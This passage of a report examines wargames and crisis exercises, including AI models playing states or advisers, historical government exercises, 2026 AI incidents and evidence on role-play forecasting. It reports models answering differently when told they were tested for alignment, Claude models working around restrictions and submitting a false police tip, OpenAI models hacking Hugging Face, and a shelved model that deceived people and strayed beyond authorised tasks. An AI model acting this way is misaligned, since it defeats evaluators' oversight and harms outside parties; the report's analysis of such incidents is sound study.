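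They suggest that escalation may come more from a game's objectives than from the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's by letting players propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

Payne's rules give their suggestion some support. In each turn, the side that took the higher action on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. In a real crisis, a concession might win over allies or allow time for talks, but this rule did not reward concessions in those ways. One model also justified a nuclear threat by citing the statement in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

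Objectives can't explain everything, though. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and reached threats of strategic strikes within 16 turns. The rules were the same, so the models must have made some difference. Most likely, a game can reward escalation, and some models respond to that reward more readily than others.

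A single sentence unrelated to the crisis can change what models choose. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war. Chupilkin varied five facts in the prompt, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and half the time told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

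With that sentence, average willingness to start a war fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model. The factors behind the answers also seemed to change. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This was mostly because success and public support had less effect; the effect of civilian victims did not clearly rise across the models.

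Human players also know they are in an exercise, and may behave better because colleagues are watching. But one remark about human values would be unlikely to cut their willingness to fight by two thirds. A researcher using models would have to try several wordings, including some that don't mention a test, before trusting any single result.

### When AI advises the President or plays Russia

At George Mason University, AI played an American adviser in one wargame and a hostile state in another. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares a human National Security Council with an AI one during a crisis over Taiwan. The humans consistently escalated and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

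This is roughly the reverse of the Stanford researchers' finding that models escalated more readily than the experts in the first turn of their game. The two games used different scenarios and instructions, and neither result supports a general rule that AI is more warlike or more peaceful than people. The National Security Institute called for more games before anyone relies on language models in national security decisions.

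The AI council was clearly good at laying out a wide range of options, and it occasionally recommended something that human decision-makers would have adopted if they had thought of it. But it was unreliable and sometimes ignored specific questions, which would be a serious fault in a real crisis meeting.

In the Arctic game of November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. ChatGPT's prompt weighted different Russian institutions and penalized escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and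 those who feared losing the public argument.

The AI was therefore a useful opponent, but the NATO players and four outside experts on Russia found it too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or tried the personal back-channel diplomacy that Russian leaders have used in past crises. Its Russia also had none of the supply problems, corruption or bad information that hamper the real one. The National Security Institute blames this partly on the prompt, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not how Putin makes decisions.

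Some of the AI's mistakes were factual. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also cited a maritime treaty to justify a safety zone around the platform, and the Latvian attaché noticed that the treaty does not provide for such zones. Players who knew less about the law might have accepted the claim and argued about how to respond to it.

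The rules in Payne's games rewarded the higher move and nearly every game went nuclear, whereas the Arctic prompt penalised escalation and Russia never made a nuclear threat. The models also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a NATO planner trying to predict Russia's behaviour could have got either a reckless or a careful Russia, depending on the instructions.

### What model players are good for, and what they would have to show

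Much of the practical work does not require a model to represent anybody. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a wargame in which a language model helps the teaching staff adjudicate moves and write intelligence summaries while students command the forces. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a first experiment with teams of people and AI in a wargame. Panda and Reddie are sceptical of games without people, but they think AI can help researchers gather data from human players.

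Before a game, an organiser could also run a draft scenario with language models a hundred times overnight and find, for example, that a deadline in the briefing changes most of the decisions. People might not react the same way, but the organiser would know to vary the deadline when human teams play.

Governments have another reason to study how models play, which is that AI may advise them in a real crisis. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI to make more strategic decisions. Payne's results are directly relevant here, at least for the models and rules Payne tested. If a restrained adviser becomes aggressive as a deadline approaches, a government would want to learn that in a game rather than in an emergency.

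A language model has difficulty standing in for a government. Running the same model many times does not help much, because it may repeat the same bias each time. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight. Researchers would need to check the model's responses against evidence from outside the model.

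The obvious check is to compare the model with many human teams that have played the same scenario, keeping some of their results from the researchers until the model has played. The model would have to disagree with the teams no more than they disagree with one another, and reproduce the minority responses as well as the common one. It would also have to do this after the first turn, when the models in the student simulations did worst.

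A language model would then have to change its decisions for the right reasons. Its decisions should change when a reckless president replaces a cautious one, or when the players learn that China has pulled its boats back, but not when a sentence mentions an alignment test. The models in these studies did react to news about the crisis. However, the pacifist teams at Stanford show a failure to respond properly to who the players are, and the alignment sentence affected decisions when it shouldn't have. The studies used different models, and a newer one might pass either test, but researchers would have to run the test to find out.

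Even a model that passed the comparison with human players would only have matched those particular players. At Stanford, they were experts playing the deputies of the President's advisers, in a simulation where the President ignored their advice about the weapon. Running the model more times cannot show whether a real Deputies Committee would make the same choices as these experts.

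## How real government reactions have differed from exercises and plans

Governments have rehearsed several wars, floods and pandemics that later happened. According to inquiries and official records, participants in some exercises found problems that nobody fixed, and in other cases officials had a plan but set it aside. Some emergencies also took a form that nobody had rehearsed.

These gaps affect forecasts of a government's response in different ways. When officials ignore a warning, the exercise may still have been a good guide to the emergency, but not to how well prepared the government would be. When officials drop a plan, the plan misleads the forecaster. A new kind of emergency can make both the exercise and the plan useless. Covid in Britain involved all three gaps.

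### Warnings that changed little

The Pentagon ran a wargame called SIGMA I-64 from 6 to 9 April 1964 to test proposed American strategies for an escalating war in Vietnam. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964), three teams of about 15 people from the government, armed forces and intelligence agencies played two moves under free adjudication, in which umpires judged the results instead of applying fixed rules. The SIGMA series continued through the 1960s. The Hoover Institution lists McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler among its players.

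The strategies did not work in the game. According to War on the Rocks, the game's director thought North Vietnam could probably absorb any air and commando raids that South Vietnam could then carry out, and still keep up its pressure on the South. This judgement did not directly cover a full American bombing campaign. The game's report also concluded that the strategy needed strong support from Congress and the public.

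Another Pentagon game did cover American bombing. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, dates it to late summer 1964 and reports that Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. Robert Johnson, the official in charge of the wider study, told the Los Angeles Times that it tested whether bombing would convince Hanoi that continuing the war would be too damaging. In theory, the regime would give in to save its industry. The study's committee, with members from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, doubted this from the start, and the game also suggested that bombing would fail.

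President Lyndon Johnson escalated anyway, and sustained bombing began within months. The Hoover Institution credits the SIGMA games with predicting the dates when the bombing would begin and the Marines would land at Da Nang, but finds little evidence that the games influenced policy. The players could predict these dates partly because some of them were senior advisers to the President and would help make the decision. Most people who play RAND's Principals Committee will not help make the real decisions.

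By then the government also had a detailed plan for bombing. Officials had drawn up a list of targets and a draft congressional resolution in May 1964, according to The New York Times's account of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. After the Gulf of Tonkin incident in August, the list allowed the administration to order air strikes at less than six hours' notice. SIGMA I-64 had produced advice to seek Congress's backing only weeks before officials drafted the resolution. They may have taken the advice that helped their plan and ignored the advice that counted against it, though they could easily have wanted a resolution without the game.

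Ignoring the games was also less obviously a mistake then than it is now. Under free adjudication, a strategy fails in the game because an umpire thinks it would fail in reality, so a general who disagrees with the umpire has little reason to change his mind. In 1966, American players and umpires were still arguing about whether bombing could get North Vietnam to negotiate.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got a warning about pandemics from Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises in 2019. The City of Chicago (2019) lists a session for HHS staff in January, one for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and the main exercise from 13 to 16 August. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies, several states and hospitals took part. The invented disease was an H7N9 flu that spread from person to person, and tourists had carried it out of China. The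 players were told 47 days into the outbreak to expect 110 million sick Americans. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) puts the toll at 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 dead.

The exercise exposed a shortage of money for a severe pandemic, confusion about federal agencies' roles, and difficulty getting accurate information to the people who needed it. According to HuffPost, citing The New York Times, the Trump administration did little to act on many of the lessons. More than a million Americans later died of Covid, so the scenario had not exaggerated how deadly a pandemic could be.

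But the administration had very little time. HHS finished its final after-action report in January 2020, the same month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid. Even a determined government would have struggled to get new money through Congress in the five months after the August exercise. The criticism is more convincing when it comes to deciding which agency leads on what, which should be quicker. Money came more easily after a real outbreak. Congress had allocated $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola, and according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, some of it supported the office that later ran Crimson Contagion.

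### Plans left unfinished, and a plan for the wrong disease

Officials began seeking federal money for a New Orleans hurricane plan in 1999. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) provided it in 2004, after nearly five years of delays. Federal, state and local officials then planned for Hurricane Pam, a fictional, slow-moving Category 3 storm that hit the city. The scenario drew on scientific research, and the planning confirmed that state and local agencies could not cope with such a storm alone.

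Planners produced draft response plans based on the Hurricane Pam exercise from early 2005, but had not finished them when Hurricane Katrina struck that August. FEMA had warned in internal slides that Katrina could be worse than the storm in the exercise. The Senate report *Hurricane Katrina* concluded that the exercise had foreshadowed most of Katrina's effects. Some officials used ideas from the drafts, with some success in critical parts of the response, but many of the exercise's warnings had little or no effect on what officials did.

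Officials made only partial use of the drafts, so work done with a plan can be compared with work done without one in the same emergency. RAND's exercises do not offer this comparison. It favours planning, but not decisively, because the officials who used an unfinished draft may have been more capable, and the drafts may have been best on the easiest problems.

Finishing the plan would not have changed New Orleans's levees. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report on its investigation, found that they were not built to withstand the most severe hurricanes. It also found that most people evacuated fairly successfully, but that the failure to get everyone out led to preventable deaths. An emergency planner can arrange buses and shelters in a year, but rebuilding the levees would have taken much longer. The Pam exercise, held one summer before the storm, came too late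 for that.

Britain had a finished pandemic plan, and in 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu outbreak. The final report concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe pandemic affecting every sector. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government kept the lessons secret from local government, so councils could hardly have acted on them.

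Critics have blamed the government for basing its early response to Covid, which is caused by a coronavirus, on a blueprint for flu, and Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, has said she regretted it, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The Inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), found in *Module 1* that the 2011 flu strategy was outdated and inflexible, and that the government had in effect abandoned it once the pandemic began.

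Officials were probably right to drop the plan. The more serious mistake was planning in detail for only one kind of pandemic, because ministers then had to invent a response while infections were rising. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that Hallett also judged the response "too little, too late". She concluded that lockdown had become necessary to prevent an unacceptable loss of life, but only because governments had failed to act promptly and effectively beforehand.

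An observer of Cygnus could have predicted that a severe pandemic would overwhelm Britain, but it would have been much harder to predict the lockdowns from a flu plan. The Inquiry has since asked for regular UK-wide exercises with published findings, and the UK Government (2025) has reported on its progress towards both.

### Why these cases make exercises look more neglected than they are

People remember these four exercises because a disaster followed, and this distorts the comparison. Suppose governments run 100 exercises that each expose a serious fault, and officials fix 60 of the faults. Emergencies later test ten of the faults at random, six fixed and four unfixed. The six fixed faults cause little scandal, while the other four lead to inquiries. Anyone who read only the inquiries would conclude that governments always ignore exercises, although they acted on 60 of the 100. Pam, Cygnus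 and the other two exercises are therefore good evidence of how warnings get lost, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

A real response is also just one outcome. If seven groups in ten close the borders during a simulated pandemic and the real government keeps them open, it has done what three groups in ten did, which doesn't refute the simulation. A response that no group had considered would be stronger evidence against the simulation, but even then a different cabinet might have acted as the players did.

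The AI events of 2026 reduce the problem of hindsight because nobody has to choose them from decades of disasters, but they were far smaller than any event in RAND's scenarios.

### A discovery about encryption

The most serious test so far of how governments respond to an AI discovery came in late 2026, when researchers found flaws in the mathematics that protects the internet. The discovery became public within a week.

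| Date in 2026 | Public event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) reports separate discoveries by AI companies and urges the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the newer standards |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms a new discovery and keeps its existing timetable |
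| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that each found weaknesses in encryption now in use |

The US government had been responding for longer than these dates suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They also consulted it about what to disclose and when. According to heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, before rumours began to spread the NSA had asked both companies to restrict such work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that describes this as a request to suspend the research.

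Those are rather different requests. The NSA did not immediately reply when the news agency AFP asked about it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. The companies have apparently kept testing what their models can do to encryption, but with tighter security and restricted access to the findings. They argue that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

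An outsider who had predicted a public order to the companies would have been wrong, and might not have known that the US government had done anything before December. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how quickly the government responded.

When the warning became public, officials already had a plan. Governments had been preparing for years to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA advised organisations to list the encryption they use, modernise the systems that manage it and identify equipment they could not update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Larger versions of established algorithms might serve as a stopgap for systems that could not switch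 yet.

Journalists describe the wider federal deadline differently. Otto reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought it forward from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must move their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption. On either account, the NSA was speeding up a migration already under way.

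Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The agency still wanted organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, a deadline Whitehouse insisted was not optional. He said the discovery may have been unexpected but was "broadly speaking in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating" (CNA, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*).

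The allies therefore responded slightly differently to the same news. The United States asked for an immediate acceleration, while the British government thought its timetable was sufficient. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the NSA was addressing classified and military networks, while the NCSC was advising everybody and encouraged organisations to move faster if they could. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, thought the British timetable was too long, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. If she had been prime minister, Britain might have chosen an earlier date on the same evidence.

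The old plan worked even though few people had expected an emergency of this kind. Officials had prepared for quantum computers rather than AI-discovered flaws, but the remedy for both was to replace the vulnerable encryption. That made the plan a no-regret option, whereas much of the British flu strategy depended on the pandemic being flu.

Luck also helped, because the newly found weaknesses do not affect the newer standards. But Anthropic's separate research of 30 November concerned two of those standards and left the company somewhat less confident in them over the long run. If the attack in that research had been practical, the plan would have directed everyone towards encryption that an attacker could break. Otto concludes that governments should judge their readiness by how easily they can replace an algorithm, instead of trusting any particular one.

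Officials were less prepared to explain the danger. On 2 December the NSA warned of a significant threat to sensitive information, while it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because adversaries can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. But the agencies named no algorithms, and their warning came two days after Anthropic's unrelated research. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin plunged and shares in security companies rose.

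By 5 December the companies and the administration were coordinating their statements. British officials had been more specific from the start, telling people that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of the country's internet traffic and that automatic updates would extend that protection. This was probably the kind of message that officials in the FlowGPT exercises wanted, since they preferred practical information to broad warnings.

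These reactions are weak evidence of how the same governments would respond to an attack. Nobody had died, no criminals were known to be using the weaknesses, and officials knew which companies had found them. Officials also never had to decide whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner while people were dying, the question that divided the Robot Insurgency players.

### Incidents that governments heard about late

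In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and other breaches led some government and technology leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. The NCSC published a statement on 5 August about incidents arising from tests of advanced AI.

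On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

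One of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

Crisis simulations usually skip the stage at which this response failed. RAND's players begin with a briefing, so they already know that something serious has gone wrong. The Philadelphia police received a false tip among other tips and had no particular reason to suspect an AI. They could not respond to an AI incident until the company had noticed it and told them, and the main decision left at that point was whether to complain.

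A scenario could test whether players notice an AI incident by placing it among routine reports in the first turn, and organisers could record how many groups did. Groups that missed it would have the same plans and authority as the others, but would start responding a turn later. In a fast-moving emergency, that delay could matter more than anything they decided afterwards.

The British government announced measures against growing AI risks on 12 October, three days after Anthropic's report. The timing alone does not establish a connection, since governments rarely prepare such measures in three days.

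### A voluntary accord

The US government's broadest response of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, so the accord also covers systems well short of superintelligence.

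On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord relies on outside auditors rather than the government testing that RAND recommended. An auditor could give officials better evidence than the developer's own word, but the company hires the auditor, and officials without their own testers may struggle to tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

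The commitments are also voluntary, which makes the government harder to predict in an emergency. If the government had the legal power to stop a dangerous system, the main question would be whether the President wanted to use it. Without that power, a forecaster also has to guess whether the company would agree. After the encryption discovery, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reminded the companies on 5 December that they had committed to act responsibly under the accord, according to Caputo and colleagues. The companies had reported the weaknesses and discussed disclosure with officials, but they also kept testing after the NSA's request. We can't tell whether they would have behaved differently without the accord, particularly as they may have made their discoveries before signing it.

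### Two companies that waited

In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern. Two companies' decisions in 2026 look like exceptions at first.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the September Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

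Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment work and said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

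In the game, a team that waits may lose everything to a rival, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could both expect to remain in business if a competitor got ahead for a few weeks. OpenAI's model failed its tests, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic postponed the start of training for a new model.

The length of the delay also matters, and the same company could sensibly accept a delay of weeks but refuse one of years. In the earlier worked example, deploying at once was worth 60, while waiting a full turn of about two years would be worth only 48 even if it made the team's system certain to be safe. At the same steady rate, a rival would get ahead during a six-week delay only about 4% of the time. Waiting would then be better if it raised the chance of safety from 80% to a little over 81%.

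Short delays may also achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate covers only timing, not any improvement in security or alignment that Anthropic makes in the meantime.

The two decisions resemble the early pauses in Intelligence Rising more than the choice at the end of the game. The facilitators doubted that the early pauses were realistic, but they are somewhat easier to believe now that two leading companies have held back within three months while competing with each other. The choice at the end of the game remains untested, because no company has yet had a system that it expected to transform society while a rival was about to deploy one of its own.

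## What a simulation can and cannot show

Most simulated emergencies never happen, and one that does gives only one outcome to compare with the simulation. Readers of an after-action report therefore usually have to judge it by how the organisers ran the exercise. Some conclusions a reader might want to draw require a more carefully run exercise than others.

Suppose several groups play national security advisers after an unexplained cyberattack, and some of them recommend calling Beijing. A reader might draw any of four conclusions, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

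| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This response is possible | Advisers might recommend calling Beijing | One run in which players can choose freely |
| This consideration drives the choice | Advisers call Beijing because they suspect a rogue AI | Runs that differ only in whom players suspect, with players assigned at random |
| This response is common | Most groups of advisers would call Beijing | Many independent runs of an unchanged scenario, with players who resemble real advisers |
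| This government will do this | The United States will call Beijing | A record of correct forecasts in comparable real cases |

The order is only rough, because claims about causes need different evidence from claims about frequency. An experiment with students could show that suspecting an AI makes people more likely to call Beijing, but not how many real advisers would. Running the same simulation many times with former officials could show how often they call without showing why they do it.

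### Designs for different claims

One run can show that people in the simulated roles might choose a response, but not that the response could be carried out. In Robot Insurgency, every group wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could.

The game designer Ellie Bartels advises wargame sponsors to make clear what they hope to learn. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions are likely to produce subjects for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses that still need testing. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Bartels writes that nobody should expect a game to credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and recommends combining games with modelling and exercises.

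In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) complain that people often confuse exploratory games with analytic ones. A game played only once can't be compared with other runs, so at best it shows one possible future, which may not be the most likely one. Even when organisers run a series of games, they often change the game between runs, which prevents a meaningful comparison.

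Their remedy is the experimental wargame. To test whether hypersonic weapons make the world less stable, researchers would randomly assign players to games with or without the weapons and compare how often somebody launches a nuclear first strike. Random assignment matters because groups of players differ. If RAND had given a special briefing only to the Robot Insurgency group made up entirely of government people, researchers could not have separated the effect of the briefing from that of the players' careers.

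Goldblum and Reddie helped build SIGNAL, a game for experiments of this kind. Researchers control which military capabilities are available by changing the cards players receive at the start. The team used the game to test a disputed theory about low-yield nuclear weapons, and found some support for the idea that having them makes nuclear use more likely. Players also substituted low-yield weapons for high-yield ones.

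Tight control can make a game less lifelike. In *Article Review 157*, Tecott (2022) reviews Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider's case for wargames as a research method. They argue that wargames have an advantage in "ecological validity", meaning how closely people's behaviour in a test matches their behaviour in the world. Players become immersed, interact with one another and face the consequences of their choices, and some of them resemble real decision-makers. But a design choice that makes a game more immersive can also make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor.

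Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an introduction from the Hoover Institution, similarly says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can explain how and why an outcome came about. Tecott finds this puzzling, because an experiment that identifies what causes a behaviour should also help researchers predict it, at least probabilistically.

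Tecott is right that a good experiment could support a conditional prediction, such as that advisers who suspect an AI are more likely to call Beijing. To predict that the United States will call Beijing, a forecaster also has to know whom the real advisers will suspect and whether the President will listen to them. Tecott also warns that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not realistic enough, because no game reproduces the stress of a decision that could kill millions of people.

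### How often does role-play predict real decisions?

The best direct test of prediction is *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), which compared three ways of predicting what the parties decided in six real disputes. The participants did not know the outcomes.

The role-players, most of them university students, each adopted a role and then read a description of the dispute. In most cases, a group included people from both sides. They held meetings and private discussions until they reached a decision or ran out of time, then matched their decision to one on a list. Other people with no special knowledge of the disputes read about them and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists received the material by email and made their predictions.

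The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, one per group. Another 290 people made 207 forecasts using unaided judgement, and 21 game theorists made 99. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Dispute | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
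| A proposed deal to distribute a company's products | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and team owners over revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steelmaker's board over new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board over one of its drugs | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses and managers over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Unaided judgement was therefore about as accurate as guessing. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (Green, 2004) tested whether the choice of disputes had been unfair to game theorists by adding three disputes of the types they preferred. Over eight disputes, including five of the original ones, role-play was right in 62% of 105 forecasts, compared with 31% of 102 forecasts by game theorists and 32% of 357 by students using unaided judgement.

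Role-play may work partly because taking a side changes how people interpret the facts. Green describes an earlier experiment in which people given the same briefing made different estimates of a fair legal judgement depending on which side's lawyer they were told to play. Real parties have the same bias. Role-players acquire this bias without trying, whereas someone predicting a dispute from outside has to imagine it for both sides at once.

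Executives of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once role-played the managers of competing generators to see how a new market would work. They behaved so differently in the role-play from how they believed the real managers would that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had hurt the company. This is one anecdote, told in hindsight, but it shows that a role-play can contradict its participants' beliefs.

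### How good is this evidence?

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) answers several criticisms of Green's 2002 study. Armstrong is not a neutral judge of the study, because the role-play results for four of its six disputes came from research by him and his colleagues. He had also told Green before the reviews that the journal would publish the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns.

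Six disputes is a small sample, but Armstrong calculates that if role-play and game theory were equally accurate, there would be only a 3% chance of results this favourable to role-play. Role-play is also still more accurate when Armstrong leaves out the drug company dispute and then each of the others in turn.

There is also little sign that the choice of disputes biased the comparison between role-play and unaided judgement. Researchers may pick disputes that are interesting because people find them hard to judge, which would make unaided judgement look worse than it is. But role-play reduced errors relative to unaided judgement by 48% in the three easiest disputes and by 50% in the three hardest.

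Critics also pointed out that the researchers already expected role-play to do well and gave different groups different amounts of time. Armstrong considers the variation in time useful because it can show whether such details matter. Armstrong answers the concern about expectations by arguing that the game theorists had more reason than the students to perform well, since Green planned to publish the game theorists' names. The people running the role-plays could still have been biased, and Armstrong suggests that someone who favours game theory should repeat the work.

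The role-play results also depend partly on judgement. If a group ran out of time, its members recorded what they thought they would have decided. This happened to the two groups of experienced people, including union negotiators and professional mediators, who played the nurses' dispute. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, but the study counts both as correct because they then chose the decision that the real parties had made.

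This is fairly good evidence that role-play can predict the outcomes of some disputes better than thinking about them from outside. A single group is still wrong more than a third of the time, so it helps to run several. In five of the six disputes in the 2002 study, most groups reached the real decision.

The outcome reached in a minority of role-plays can also be the one that happens. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between an institute of forecasters and its journal's publisher. The parties cancelled their contract in 42% of role-plays, while only 12% of predictions from unaided judgement expected them to. The real parties cancelled. Anyone who followed the majority of role-plays would have expected an agreement, but the full range of results would at least have given them reason to prepare for a cancellation.

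### Why an AI crisis may be harder to predict

Green's participants chose from a list of three to six decisions that always included the real one. Nobody has such a list in a real AI crisis. If a government had 20 plausible responses, a random guess would be right only 5% of the time, and the government might choose a response that nobody had listed. Role-play could still do better than guessing, but there is no reason to expect it to be right 62% of the time.

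Many AI exercises also lack the interaction between parties that most of Green's role-plays had. RAND's players usually sit on one American committee, and nobody plays the Chinese government. This most resembles Green's drug company dispute, in which everyone played a board member and nobody represented the consumers. It was the only one of the original six disputes in which game theorists forecast the outcome more accurately than role-players. Role-play was still much more accurate than unaided judgement in that dispute, so a single-committee exercise may have some value as a forecast. Exercises with rival teams, such as Intelligence Rising, are closer to the other five disputes.

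AI scenarios also rest on poorer information than the descriptions of the original disputes. Informed observers wrote those descriptions, and the chief union and management negotiators in the nurses' case helped with the research. An AI scenario describes an event that has not happened, involving systems that may not exist yet. Even if the players respond as a real cabinet would, the real crisis will differ from the scenario, and a small difference in the evidence can reverse a decision.

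None of the six original disputes involved armed force, and students probably had some idea of what nurses and managers want from a pay deal. They would have more trouble imagining what a government wants from a company whose model has escaped. But students predicted the behaviour of company directors and football team owners reasonably well without being either. The lack of serving cabinet members may therefore matter less in AI exercises than the lack of an opponent or a reliable briefing.

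### What four runs can establish

Organisers who aren't trying to predict a particular government may still want to know how common a response is. All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted to cooperate with China after learning that AI agents were responsible. If a proportion *p* of all comparable groups would want this, the chance that four independent groups all want it is *p*⁴. When *p* is 0.47, that chance is about 5%, so a response that fewer than half of all groups favour could still be unanimous in four runs.

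The lowest frequency reasonably compatible with the result is 47%, which statisticians call the one-sided 95% lower bound. More runs raise this bound, but rather slowly.

| Independent runs, all with the same response | Lower bound on how common the response is |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the frequency of an event that was never observed. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern. If a proportion *p* of games include such a delay, the chance of seeing none in 43 is (1 − *p*)⁴³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%. The result is therefore compatible with a delay in one game in 15. If only the 17 games with completed forms are counted, the upper bound is 16%.

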